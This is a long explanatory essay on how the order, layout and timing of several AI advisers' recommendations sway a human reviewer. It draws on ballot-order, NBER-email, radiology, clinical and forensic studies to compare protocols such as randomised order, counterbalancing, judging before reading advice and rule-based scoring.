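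The main drawback is that advisers can't correct each other. An adviser that used last year's budget won't learn about the new figures from one that noticed them. Sealed verdicts can also be uninformative when one answer is likely from the start. For example, if a proposal is already 70% likely to be sound, the weaker of two experts might say "sound" whatever it finds. If that expert instead gave an honest probability, it would report 81% after a favourable finding and 56% after an unfavourable one, so the reviewer could tell them apart.

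A second round, in which advisers comment on each other's recommendations, would recover some of the lost corrections. The funder should keep the sealed versions in the file so the reviewer can see which advisers agreed from the start and which changed their answer after reading the others'.

### Random order

Recommendations that advisers wrote separately make sense in any order, so the funder can choose the order at random. With three advisers, each then has a one-in-three chance of appearing in any given position, and no developer can arrange a better position for its adviser.

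Randomizing the order does not reduce the order effect on any single decision. With one approval and two rejections, the fully sensitive step-by-step reviewer ends above 0.5 only if the approval comes last. If her threshold is 0.5, she approves in a third of random orders, and each of those approvals is wrong by Bayes' rule.

If the approving adviser could always go last, the reviewer would approve every such proposal, so the lottery prevents two-thirds of these errors. Always putting that adviser first would prevent all of them. But the funder would need to know in advance which adviser was wrong and how the reviewer judges, and would then have no need for the reviewer.

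Applicants may object that randomising the order can lead to different decisions on identical proposals. Randomising gives everyone the same chance of bad luck, but that doesn't answer the objection. It also prevents the funder from choosing an order that helps the reader, such as background before detail.

The draw should take place after the advisers have submitted, so that none of them can tailor a recommendation to a known position. Center for Civic Design's *Ballot Order* (2025), a guide for American election officials, similarly recommends publishing the order of names only after the candidate filing deadline. It recommends bingo cages and lottery machines over computer programs, on the grounds that onlookers can follow them and that a computer can't repeat its result. The second objection seems overstated, because a program that starts from a published number gives the same order every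 time. The funder could take that number from a public lottery held after submissions close.

### Lists of papers and names on ballots

Some of the best evidence on position comes from lists people read outside the laboratory. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, emails a list of new working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers every Monday. Until September 2015, the papers appeared in the order in which staff finished checking them. According to Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues in *It's Good to Be First*, this order was effectively random because a paper's place was unrelated to signs of quality such as a highly cited author.

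Papers at the top of the list got about 39% more views, 34% more downloads and 31% more citations. Feenberg and colleagues report 33%, 29% and 27% because they treated differences on a logarithmic scale as percentages. Papers in last place also got more views and downloads, but not clearly more citations. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that busy people skim and notice the most prominent places.

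The gain in views from being listed first was only slightly smaller among subscribers with university email addresses, so expertise gave little protection against the order effect. The gain seemed larger in lists of more than 20 papers than in shorter ones, so it might be even smaller with three recommendations.

After this study, the NBER began randomising the order of papers separately for each email. Its president told subscribers that roughly equal numbers would see a given paper in each position, as Quartz reported in *Data-shamed, economists are turning an influential email into an experiment about bias*. If everyone received the same 20 papers, each paper would come first for about 1,150 people. Skimmers would still favour the papers at the top of their copy, but that advantage would be spread about evenly across the papers.

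When everyone sees the same randomly drawn order, the draw is fair, but one option gets the whole benefit of being listed first. For local elections, California draws one random alphabet per election and lists the candidates in that order on every ballot. Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, studied 29,076 of these elections and found that first place added 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's share of the vote and 4.7 to 5.8 points to the chance of winning.

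For statewide offices, California also rotates the order. The random alphabet sets the order in the first of 80 districts, and in each following district the name at the top moves to the bottom. With five candidates, each comes first in 16 districts. Ho and Imai (2008) found in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* that being listed first raised major-party candidates' vote share by about two percentage points in primaries. They detected no effect on these candidates in general elections, where party labels give voters more information.

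In 7 of 59 primaries, the runner-up's gain from being listed first may have been larger than the winner's lead. Rotation had already divided the first position among the candidates in these contests, so the result might have been different only if the runner-up had been listed first on every ballot.

New Hampshire used to randomise and rotate too, but it dropped rotation for the 2008 primaries and drew a single starting letter, Z. After Z the alphabet starts again at A, so every Democratic ballot listed Hillary Clinton above Barack Obama. She won after trailing by as much as 13 points in the polls. Miller (2010), in *Election by Lottery*, points to the ballot order as a possible cause that most commentators ignored. One election can't show whether ballot order caused the result, but rotation would have largely kept the question from arising.

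Drawing the order by lot, even without rotating it, stops the same people from benefiting every time. Edwards compared state legislatures and found that states with alphabetical ballots elect disproportionately many people whose surnames come early in the alphabet. A screen that always lists AI advisers alphabetically could give one company's system a similar lasting advantage.

First place can help some people more than others, even when everyone has an equal chance of getting it. Freeder and colleagues found that, among candidates who didn't already hold the office, first place added 1.9 points for non-white candidates and 1.2 for white ones, perhaps because voters were otherwise more likely to overlook the non-white candidates. A little-known AI adviser might likewise gain more than a famous one from being randomly placed first.

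Compensating a weak adviser with a supposedly better place, instead of ordering the recommendations by lottery, would be risky because first place isn't always better. MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects* describes a study of California's 1998 general election in which candidates listed last gained votes as often as those listed first.

These figures don't predict how large the effect on a reviewer would be. A voter picks one name from the list, and a subscriber may open only one paper, but a reviewer uses all the recommendations to judge something else. The ballots and emails are better evidence of how different ways of randomising spread a position effect across the items than of how large that effect would be for a reviewer.

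### Several reviewers, several orders

Rotation and separate draws even out the effect of position because many people respond to the same list. A funder can do something similar, which researchers call counterbalancing, by having several reviewers judge each proposal and giving each reviewer the recommendations in a different order.

With n advisers, the number of possible orders is:

n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 2 × 1

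Rotation needs only n orders for n advisers. With advisers A, B and C, the orders are ABC, BCA and CAB, so each adviser appears once in each position. But B comes immediately after A in two of these orders and never immediately before it. If A tends to give extreme scores, the contrast will usually help or hurt B's more moderate scores.

A more careful design also has each adviser immediately follow each of the others equally often. With four advisers, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB achieve this. For n advisers, the design needs n orders if n is even and generally 2n if n is odd.

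| Advisers | All possible orders | Rotation | Balanced for the preceding adviser too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 120 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 10 | 10 |

If three fully sensitive step-by-step reviewers read the funder's original file, with two approvals and a rejection, in rotated orders, they end at 33%, 57% and 71%. Their average is 54%, close to the 58% that Bayes' rule gives, and two of the three approve. For the file with one approval and two rejections, the average is 34%, while Bayes' rule gives 20%. Both averages are on the same side of 50% as the Bayes' rule figures, and neither depends on which reviewer got which order if the reviewers are alike.

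Averaging can't remove a mistake that reviewers make in every order. If the second approving adviser had copied the first, the right probability for the original file would be 37%, but reviewers who didn't know about the copying would still average 54% and approve.

The funder should assign reviewers to orders at random. If the strictest reviewer always got the same order, the funder could confuse her strictness with an effect of that order. Ho and Imai had to account for a similar problem in California, where the rotation of candidates' names on the ballot follows geography because the state numbers its districts roughly from north to south.

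Counterbalancing adds almost no work for a panel of three reviewers who would all read every file anyway. For a funder with one reviewer per proposal, it triples the reading. Rotating the order from one proposal to the next takes less work and gives each adviser a turn at being read first, but each applicant's proposal is still judged after the recommendations are read in only one order.

### All on one page, or one at a time

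A reviewer who sees all the recommendations on one page doesn't have to remember the early ones, so a side-by-side display should reduce any recency effect caused by forgetting. It also makes some details easier to judge.

In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the intact one and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one. Without a second dictionary for comparison, people can't easily tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot. Similarly, a reviewer may not know whether an adviser that checked 12 of a proposal's references checked many until she sees that another checked 60.

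Showing recommendations side by side can also make a small difference look important because it is easy to see. Two advisers who score a proposal 7.2 and 7.4 practically agree, but their scores can look like a disagreement when they appear in adjacent columns.

People still read a side-by-side display in some order. The NBER's email and California's ballots both show everything at once, and being listed first mattered in both. Feenberg and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which people looked at the first two results in a list for equally long but then paid disproportionate attention to the first. In the age-guessing experiment by Scheunemann and colleagues, people gave later advice very little weight even though the earlier advice stayed on the screen. A side-by-side display therefore needs a random or rotated order as much as a sequence does.

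Layout can have an effect separate from order. *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* examined 2022 elections in which voters ranked candidates on a grid. Voters seemed fairly insensitive to particular positions, but some ranked candidates in a geometric pattern on the grid, even when the names were in fully random order. Shuffling the columns of a comparison table won't stop reviewers from ranking in this way.

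A side-by-side page also makes it easy to count votes. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Govers and colleagues on social media discussions, in which showing the percentage of commenters who agreed increased conformity with the majority. A banner reading "2 of 3 advisers approve" could likewise push a reviewer toward the majority before she reads any of the advisers' reasons.

Showing the recommendations one at a time makes it easier to ensure that the reviewer opens all of them. A funder could combine the two displays by having her open each recommendation separately and then showing her all three on one page in a new order. We can't tell from the dictionaries or the age estimates how much this would help with AI recommendations. To find out, an experimenter would randomly assign reviewers to the different displays and vary the order within each.

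### A common template and a length limit

A template makes every adviser answer the same questions in the same format. The funder might ask for a probability that the proposal is sound, the main reason for approval, the main reason for rejection, and a comment on the budget, the science and the team, all in at most 300 words.

Each requirement limits a particular kind of influence. A probability shows how sure an adviser is, which a bare "approve" doesn't. An adviser that has to comment on the science can't base its recommendation on the budget alone. A template can also require statistics to include failures as well as successes. The word limit keeps an adviser from gaining influence through length alone, as may have happened in the detective debates.

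A template also removes most of an adviser's personality, but there is less reason to think this matters. The human-like AIs that Tsuchiya and Baba tested had no clear extra influence, although one participant complained that "The third agent, William, felt a bit pushy".

Shortening the recommendations does not remove the order effect and may reverse it. The belief-adjustment model predicts that a reviewer who reads short, simple items and decides at the end will give more weight to the first items (primacy) than to the last (recency), but this prediction is doubtful.

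A template also frames every adviser's recommendation in the same way. If its first question is about the budget, all three advisers will begin with the budget, and the reviewer may give it more weight than any of them intended. The funder could vary the order of the questions from file to file. It could also arrange the page by topic, with adviser A first on the budget, B first on the science and C first on the team, so that no adviser opens every discussion. The reviewer might then find it harder to follow any one adviser's overall argument.

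A length limit most disadvantages the adviser with the most complicated case. An objection that depends on a long calculation may not fit into 300 words, while a simple claim such as "the team is excellent" will. The adviser can put the calculation in a linked appendix, but that helps only if reviewers read it.

### Restatement by a third party

In a stricter version, advisers write as they like, and a third party restates every recommendation in plain, uniform language. This can remove jargon, flattery and loaded wording that a template would let through, but it also gives the third party a great deal of influence.

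Wang and colleagues tested something close to a slanted restatement by hand-editing AI summaries of customer reviews to be either positive or negative, so some contradicted the reviews that participants read. They estimated that reading a negative summary before the reviews made attitudes about 1.5 points more negative on a five-point scale, while reading a positive one made them about 0.3 points more positive. People had already seen the seller's description, which may have left them little room to become more positive. When people read the summary after the reviews, the shifts were about 0.6 points for negative summaries and 0.2 for positive ones.

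Reading the original reviews did help. When they disagreed with the summary, they moved attitudes by about 0.7 points more than the summary did. Participants also rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. A reviewer might similarly underestimate the restater's influence on her.

Given these results, the funder faces a tradeoff in where to put a restatement. Putting it before the originals can keep an adviser's loaded wording from making the first impression, but any slant in the restatement has the most effect there. Putting it after them is safer but too late to prevent that first impression.

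A restater can distort the whole file without slanting any one recommendation. In the experiment by Govers and colleagues, AI summaries made polarised discussions look balanced. Similarly, a reviewer might read a calm paragraph saying that the advisers "raise some concerns" when one of them has found a fatal error.

An AI restater may also have order effects. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) had 17 language models choose between products. When ratings or prices matched, 13 of the models were sensitive to the order, and they usually favoured the option they had seen second. This result is a reason to be careful about giving one model all the recommendations in a single prompt, although choosing a product differs from summarising a file.

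The funder can avoid this by having the restater restate each recommendation in a separate session, without seeing the others. Each adviser could then check the restatement of its own recommendation and object to errors before the reviewer sees it. This takes more time, and an adviser with a stake in the result also has a reason to object to wording that is accurate but unflattering.

### Exchanges with replies

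Advisers who submit sealed recommendations can't respond to each other, so the funder may want them to debate as well. In simultaneous rounds, the funder releases each round's statements together, and the advisers read them before writing their next ones. Each side then writes a final statement of equal length, again at the same time.

This arrangement gives both sides the same number of chances to reply, unlike an alternating debate. But an error in one round goes uncorrected until the next, and the two sides may spend a round discussing different things.

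Because neither side can answer the other's final statement, protocols commonly ban new evidence at that stage, so each side can only interpret what is already in the file. Someone has to enforce this rule, and the ban will sometimes exclude a document that would have exposed a false claim from the previous round.

"Equal length" is also ambiguous when there are more than two advisers. If two argue for rejection and one for approval, giving each adviser equal space means the case for rejection gets twice as many words, while giving each side equal space means the lone adviser gets twice as many words as either opponent. Dividing the space by side seems fairer if the two rejecting advisers make the same points, and dividing it by adviser seems fairer if they have found different problems.

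In simultaneous rounds, the reviewer still has to read one side first. The funder can counterbalance the order because statements from the same round don't answer each other. Half of the reviewers can read the approving side first in every round, and the other half the rejecting side. For a single reviewer, the funder can toss a coin to choose which side the reviewer reads first in the opening round, then alternate.

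The same method doesn't work for an alternating debate. Suppose one adviser writes that the project will cost 140, the next replies that this figure uses last year's budget, and the first answers that the new budget leaves out the equipment. In reverse order, the reviewer would read about missing equipment before seeing either budget. Rewriting the speeches to make sense in that order wouldn't solve the problem, because the second adviser might never have mentioned last year's budget if it had spoken first.

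To balance the chances to speak first and last in an alternating debate, an organiser has to run it twice, with each side opening once, give the two transcripts to different reviewers, and average their judgements. This doubles the number of debates.

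## Protocols that fix when and how the reviewer judges

Even if a funder seals and shuffles the recommendations, the reviewer may form her opinion while reading the first one. The funder can also set rules for when she commits to a judgement and how she combines several recommendations into one decision.

### A judgement before any advice

Under the simplest rule, the reviewer reads the proposal and records her own judgement before opening the recommendations. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this rule in a randomised experiment with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, the trainees chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons. An answer was correct only if both choices matched an expert panel's.

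One group of 80 chose a plan and a reason, read an AI recommendation and then chose again. Another 80 read the recommendation before choosing, and could revise their choice after a prompt to reread the scenario. The remaining 80 had no AI. Half of the recommendations matched the experts' answer and half contained a plausible error. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and the error was to mistake the silence for a lack of engagement.

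| Outcome | Judged first | Read the recommendation first |
|---|---|---|
| correct after a misleading recommendation | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| copied the misleading recommendation in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| correct after a sound recommendation | 65.2% | 66.2% |

These figures cover the 148 people in the two AI groups who passed checks for attention and speed. Including the others gave a similar result for misleading recommendations.

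Judging first had no detectable cost when the recommendation was sound, but the experiment was too small to rule one out. Converted roughly into percentages, Yan's 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 3. The cost matters because most advisers are right more often than the half-misleading AI in this experiment. If q is the share of recommendations that are misleading, the observed figures imply:

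change in accuracy from judging first = 16.2 × q − 1.0 × (1 − q)

When 10% of recommendations are misleading, the reviewer gains about 0.7 points by judging first. If judging first actually lowered the score by 12 points when the advice is sound, the same reviewer would lose about 9 points overall.

Yan did not preregister the analysis. The two procedures differed both in timing and in whether they included the prompt to reread, so the experiment supports using the whole procedure to guard against bad advice but does not show which part helped.

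### Radiologists and physicians

Radiology has used this rule for longer. With many approved imaging products, the radiologist reads the image alone and then checks it again with the AI's results. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* calls this the second-reader approach.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared having reviewers judge before seeing the AI's output with showing it from the start. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. When the AI flagged a finding, the 11 radiologists who saw its output from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the eight who judged first. The gap was 11 points for findings that were not critical to the animal's health and 2 points for critical findings, perhaps because the radiologists took more care over the critical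 ones.

Accuracy was 91% for participants who saw the AI's output from the start and 90% for those who judged first. On the findings that radiologists dispute least, judging first lowered accuracy from 96% to 94% when the AI was right and raised it from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong. With so few participants, all these differences are uncertain.

Earlier experiments with lay people had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which people predicted slightly better when they judged before seeing the AI's advice, one in which they relied less on wrong advice, and one in which the order made no difference.

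A later trial tested the same choice with physicians and a language model, so it is not a direct replication. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 clinicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. The 3-point difference between the final scores could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first (1.1 to 16).

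The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so clinicians could benefit from relying on it more. In contrast, Yan's trainees used an AI that was wrong half the time. Judging first seems to reduce the influence of both good and bad advice, so it would be most useful when the advisers are unreliable.

### When the reviewer's own answer becomes the anchor

A reviewer who writes down a judgement may then defend it. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists who gave their own answers before seeing the AI's output changed only 70 of 10,560 answers afterwards. Those 70 were about 5% of the answers that had disagreed with the AI.

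They probably changed too few answers. They were right on 90% of findings and the AI on 94%, and they still disagreed with it on 11%. One side must be right on a yes-or-no finding, so the AI must have been right in about two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. Yan's trainees changed their answers more readily. After sound recommendations, 19.5% of their answers went from wrong to right, and after misleading ones, 10.3% went from right to wrong.

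One advantage of the reviewer's own anchor over an adviser's is that she takes it from the proposal, so no adviser can choose it. In the belief-adjustment model, someone who judges only at the end overweights the first item because she had no opinion before reading it. Recording a judgement first should remove that cause of primacy. It should not affect recency in someone who revises her opinion after each item, because the difference the model predicts between two orders does not depend on her starting opinion.

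The funder can try to make it easier for the reviewer to move away from her first answer. It could ask her for a probability and reasons instead of a verdict, and hide them while she reads the advice. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists instead saw their own earlier ratings next to the AI's output when they reassessed mammograms four weeks after first reading them. The paper warns that its results therefore describe reassessment in an anchored setting. Hiding the first answer would help less if the reviewer had written it only ten minutes earlier.

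Protocols should also hide the reviewer's initial answer from the AI advisers. In a sample of 58 cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. The AI seems to have anchored on the clinician's diagnoses, so its agreement was weaker evidence for those diagnoses than it appeared.

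An adviser that knows the reviewer's answer can also argue against it. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), some people made a decision and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They relied too much on the AI about as often as people who read an ordinary explanation. The researchers suspect that the tailored argument cancelled the benefit of deciding first.

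### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic science has a stricter version of judging first. An examiner who compares a smudged crime-scene fingerprint with a suspect's clean one may begin to see the suspect's features in the smudge. The FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to the 2004 Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI later emphasized a linear procedure, partly in response to circular reasoning in that case.

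In linear sequential unmasking, the examiner studies the crime-scene print alone and writes down its distinctive features before seeing the suspect's print. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the procedure then limits how she may change her notes and requires her to document any changes. Otgaar and colleagues describe an expanded version that also covers other information, in which the examiner starts with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

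Irrelevant information can affect forensic examiners' judgements. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements of the same prints after being led to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. A review cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. These results don't measure how much sequential unmasking reduces the bias.

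*Science, evidence, law, and justice* cites a model by Bill Thompson in which irrelevant information makes examiners more willing to declare a match and markedly raises the risk of convicting an innocent person. It offers the model in response to critics who argue that examiners decide more accurately when they know the context. Context can also lead to double counting. If a confession sways the fingerprint examiner and the court then hears both the confession and the examiner's report, the confession influences the verdict both directly and through the report.

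Which parts of the procedure suit AI advice seems to depend on whether the reviewer makes the final decision. A funder that intends to combine her opinion with the advisers' should keep hers free of their influence, as a court should want from its examiner. But if she makes the final decision, the recommendations are relevant evidence and she ought to change her mind when they are good. Limiting her changes would then be a mistake, though recording what changed and which recommendation prompted it would still let someone else check her reasoning.

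The funder could also borrow the idea of starting with the least biasing information, by showing each adviser's calculations and quotations from the proposal before its verdict. The reviewer could then check them without knowing which verdict they were meant to support. This doesn't determine which of three similar advisers she should read first, so the funder would still need to randomize their order.

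### A running judgement or one at the end

After recording her own view, the reviewer could update it after each recommendation or wait until she has read them all. Updating after each one gives the funder a record of which recommendation changed her view and by how much. That record can show whether her view always shifts sharply after the last recommendation, which a single final answer would not.

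But asking reviewers to record a provisional judgement can change what they decide. In the Polish criminal cases, giving provisional ratings strengthened the recency effect. If the recommendations arrive weeks apart, reviewers may instead hold more firmly to an opinion they stated early, as did people who had evaluated the first message about the Patriot Act.

For most files, a single judgement at the end therefore seems the safer default. After each recommendation, the reviewer could note its best point and any error she found, without saying whether she would approve. She may still update silently as she reads, as the belief-adjustment model predicts when the documents are complex. To monitor for order effects, the funder could ask for a judgement after each recommendation in a random tenth of files, though those files may show more recency than the rest.

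### Separate scores and a rule set in advance

Under a stricter protocol, the reviewer scores each recommendation separately on fixed criteria but does not combine them. A rule that the funder wrote beforehand turns the scores into a decision.

Suppose she gives each recommendation a mark out of 10 for the accuracy of its facts, the evidence she can check, and its coverage of the budget, science and team. Its score is the average mark divided by 10. The funder weights each adviser by its record, using the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio. That gives 0.85 for an adviser who is right 70% of the time, since ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85, and 1.39 for one who is right 80% of the time. Approvals count as positive and rejections as negative:

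total = sum of (direction × weight × score)

The funder approves if the total is above zero.

| Recommendation | Marks | Score | Direction × weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | 9, 8, 7 | 0.8 | +0.85 | +0.68 |
| approve | 6, 5, 4 | 0.5 | +0.85 | +0.42 |
| reject | 10, 9, 8 | 0.9 | −1.39 | −1.25 |
| total | | | | −0.15 |

The rule rejects the proposal. If every score were 1, the total would be +0.31, which corresponds to the 58% from Bayes' rule. The scores reduce the influence of poorly argued recommendations. This adjustment is a rule of thumb and doesn't follow from Bayes' rule.

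Addition gives the same total in any order, so an order effect can come from the scores but not from the combining step. After two approvals, the rejection may seem harsh by contrast, and the reviewer may give it an average mark of 7.5 instead of 9. Its contribution then shrinks to −1.04, the total becomes +0.06, and the rule yields an approval. Any average mark below about 7.9 would have the same effect.

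Scores can drift for other reasons too. The reviewer may decide what a 7 means only after a few recommendations, or become less careful as she tires. If she knows the weights, she can adjust her marks until the rule gives the answer she already prefers. The funder can reduce drift by giving written examples of what each mark means, hiding the total, and locking each score before she opens the next recommendation. It could also assign a different person to score each adviser, although one strict scorer could then change the decision. Rotating the scorers across files would spread a strict scorer's effect evenly across the advisers.

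Some evidence supports the combining step. Tsuchiya and Baba cite research in which simple averaging or majority voting was usually more accurate than people who deliberately chose among the opinions. That research doesn't test whether separate scoring reduces order effects.

A fixed rule can also give wrong results when its assumptions are wrong. If the second approving adviser copied the first, its weight should be zero, but the funder can set that weight correctly only if it knows about the copying. An additive rule also lets two mild approvals outweigh a rejection based on a forged ethics certificate. The funder can prevent this by specifying in advance that any confirmed fatal flaw overrides the total. A general right to override would be more flexible, but it would let the order of the recommendations affect the decision again through the reviewer's overall impression.

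### Second opinions

A funder could also treat one AI as the main adviser and use another to check it. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three preregistered experiments on second opinions. Participants decided whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI that was right on 15 of 20. They saw its answer before making their own judgment.

In the experiment with 428 people, some participants also saw a second opinion from another crowd worker. When these workers usually agreed with the AI, participants followed its wrong answers 12 percentage points less often than people without a second opinion, but rejected its right answers 6 points more often. Because the AI was right three-quarters of the time, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and accuracy did not clearly change. By these figures, a second opinion on every case would improve accuracy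 only if the main AI were right less than about two-thirds of the time.

Disagreement made people rely on the AI less, whether or not it was right, but agreement did not make them rely on it more. Lu and colleagues suggest that people used disagreement as a quick sign of the AI's quality instead of working out which answer was correct.

Another experiment, with 516 people, labeled the second opinion as coming from either a crowd worker or another AI. The label made no clear difference. But crowd workers had written the second opinions in both cases, so the experiment didn't test a real second AI, which might make different mistakes.

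In the last experiment, some of the 336 participants could request a second opinion when they wanted one. Only about a third of those with the option ever used it. The 31 who used it and whose second opinions mostly agreed with the AI followed wrong AI answers 47% of the time, compared with 61% for similar people without the option. They did not clearly reject more right AI answers. This evidence is promising but weak, because people who ask for a second opinion may differ from others in ways that matching on education and similar traits can't capture.

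The contrastive-explanation experiment also showed people an alternative to the AI's suggestion, but found no reduction in overreliance. When the AI was wrong, the alternative was even worse, so considering it couldn't lead anyone to the right answer.

Lu and colleagues displayed the AI's answer and the second opinion together when they gave both automatically, so they did not test order. When the reviewer has to request a second opinion, the main adviser always comes first, so a funder that uses this protocol should rotate which adviser is the main one.

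### Rereading in reverse order

The belief-adjustment model suggests that rereading the recommendations from last to first may only change which adviser benefits, rather than balance their influence. Suppose the fully sensitive step-by-step reviewer reads approve, approve, reject and ends at 33%. If she rereads them in reverse and reacts as strongly as before, the two approvals come last and she ends at 69%. If she starts with reject, approve, approve, she ends the first reading at 71% and the second at 36%.

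Averaging her judgements after the two readings works better, giving 51% from one starting order and 54% from the other. A real reader would remember the documents and probably react less the second time, so the average would favour her first reading. The funder could instead ask a second reviewer to read the documents in reverse order.

Yan's experiment suggests that rereading alone may not help much. Participants who read the recommendation first were asked to reread the scenario before their final answer, and they still copied misleading recommendations in full almost half the time. The experiment had no group that skipped the rereading, so we can't tell whether it helped a little. Participants were also asked to reread the scenario, whereas a reviewer rereading in reverse would go back to the advice.

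### Warnings and training

Warnings are easy to add, but they tend to make people more suspicious of advice without making them better at judging it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered logic questions or estimated quantities in images, read advice from a language model and then answered again. The advice came with a disclaimer, highlighted uncertainty or left its answer implicit. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally did not make people better at choosing when to rely on the model.

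A reviewer warned about order effects would also have to guess which way to correct for them, much as most readers of the detective debates couldn't tell which side had used a manipulation.

Training may help more if it teaches people about a particular AI's mistakes. Lu and colleagues cite several studies in which training people before they used an AI reduced inappropriate reliance. Training aimed at order effects has been less successful. In earlier experiments, recency effects persisted despite both instruction and practice with feedback.

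Practice at judging first may not build a lasting skill either. About two weeks after Yan's main experiment, participants answered six new questions without AI. Those who had judged first were right 47% of the time, compared with 41% for those who had read the recommendation first, a difference that could be due to chance. The funder should probably keep the rule for every file instead of relying on reviewers to learn to judge first on their own.

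### Tests with several AI advisers

Fogliato and colleagues, Everett and colleagues, and Yan each used a single AI to test the effect of judging before seeing its recommendation. Tsuchiya and Baba used up to five AIs, and Liu and Sinchaisri used two, but all their participants judged first, so neither experiment shows what effect this had. Judging first also offers limited protection. When three AIs all contradicted a correct first answer, Tsuchiya and Baba's participants gave it up more than half the time.

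Studies of second opinions have come closer to a proper test. Lu and colleagues randomly assigned people to see one opinion or two, but the second was only labelled as coming from another AI. Tsuchiya and Baba randomly varied the number of real AI advisers, which tests the value of more opinions but not of a second opinion given on request.

An experimenter could test whether judging before reading the advice protects a reviewer from order effects by randomly assigning people to judge first or go straight to the advice, and putting the rejection first or last within each group. Suppose moving the rejection to the end changes approval by 12 points among people who go straight to the advice and by 5 points among those who judge first (invented figures). Judging first would then have reduced the order effect by 7 points.

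Such a test needs many people because it compares two differences. If each person judges one proposal, detecting a 10-point reduction with 80% power takes nearly 800 people in each of the four groups, or more than 3,000 in total. The experimenter could also test separate scoring on the same files by checking whether a recommendation's score changes with its place in the sequence.
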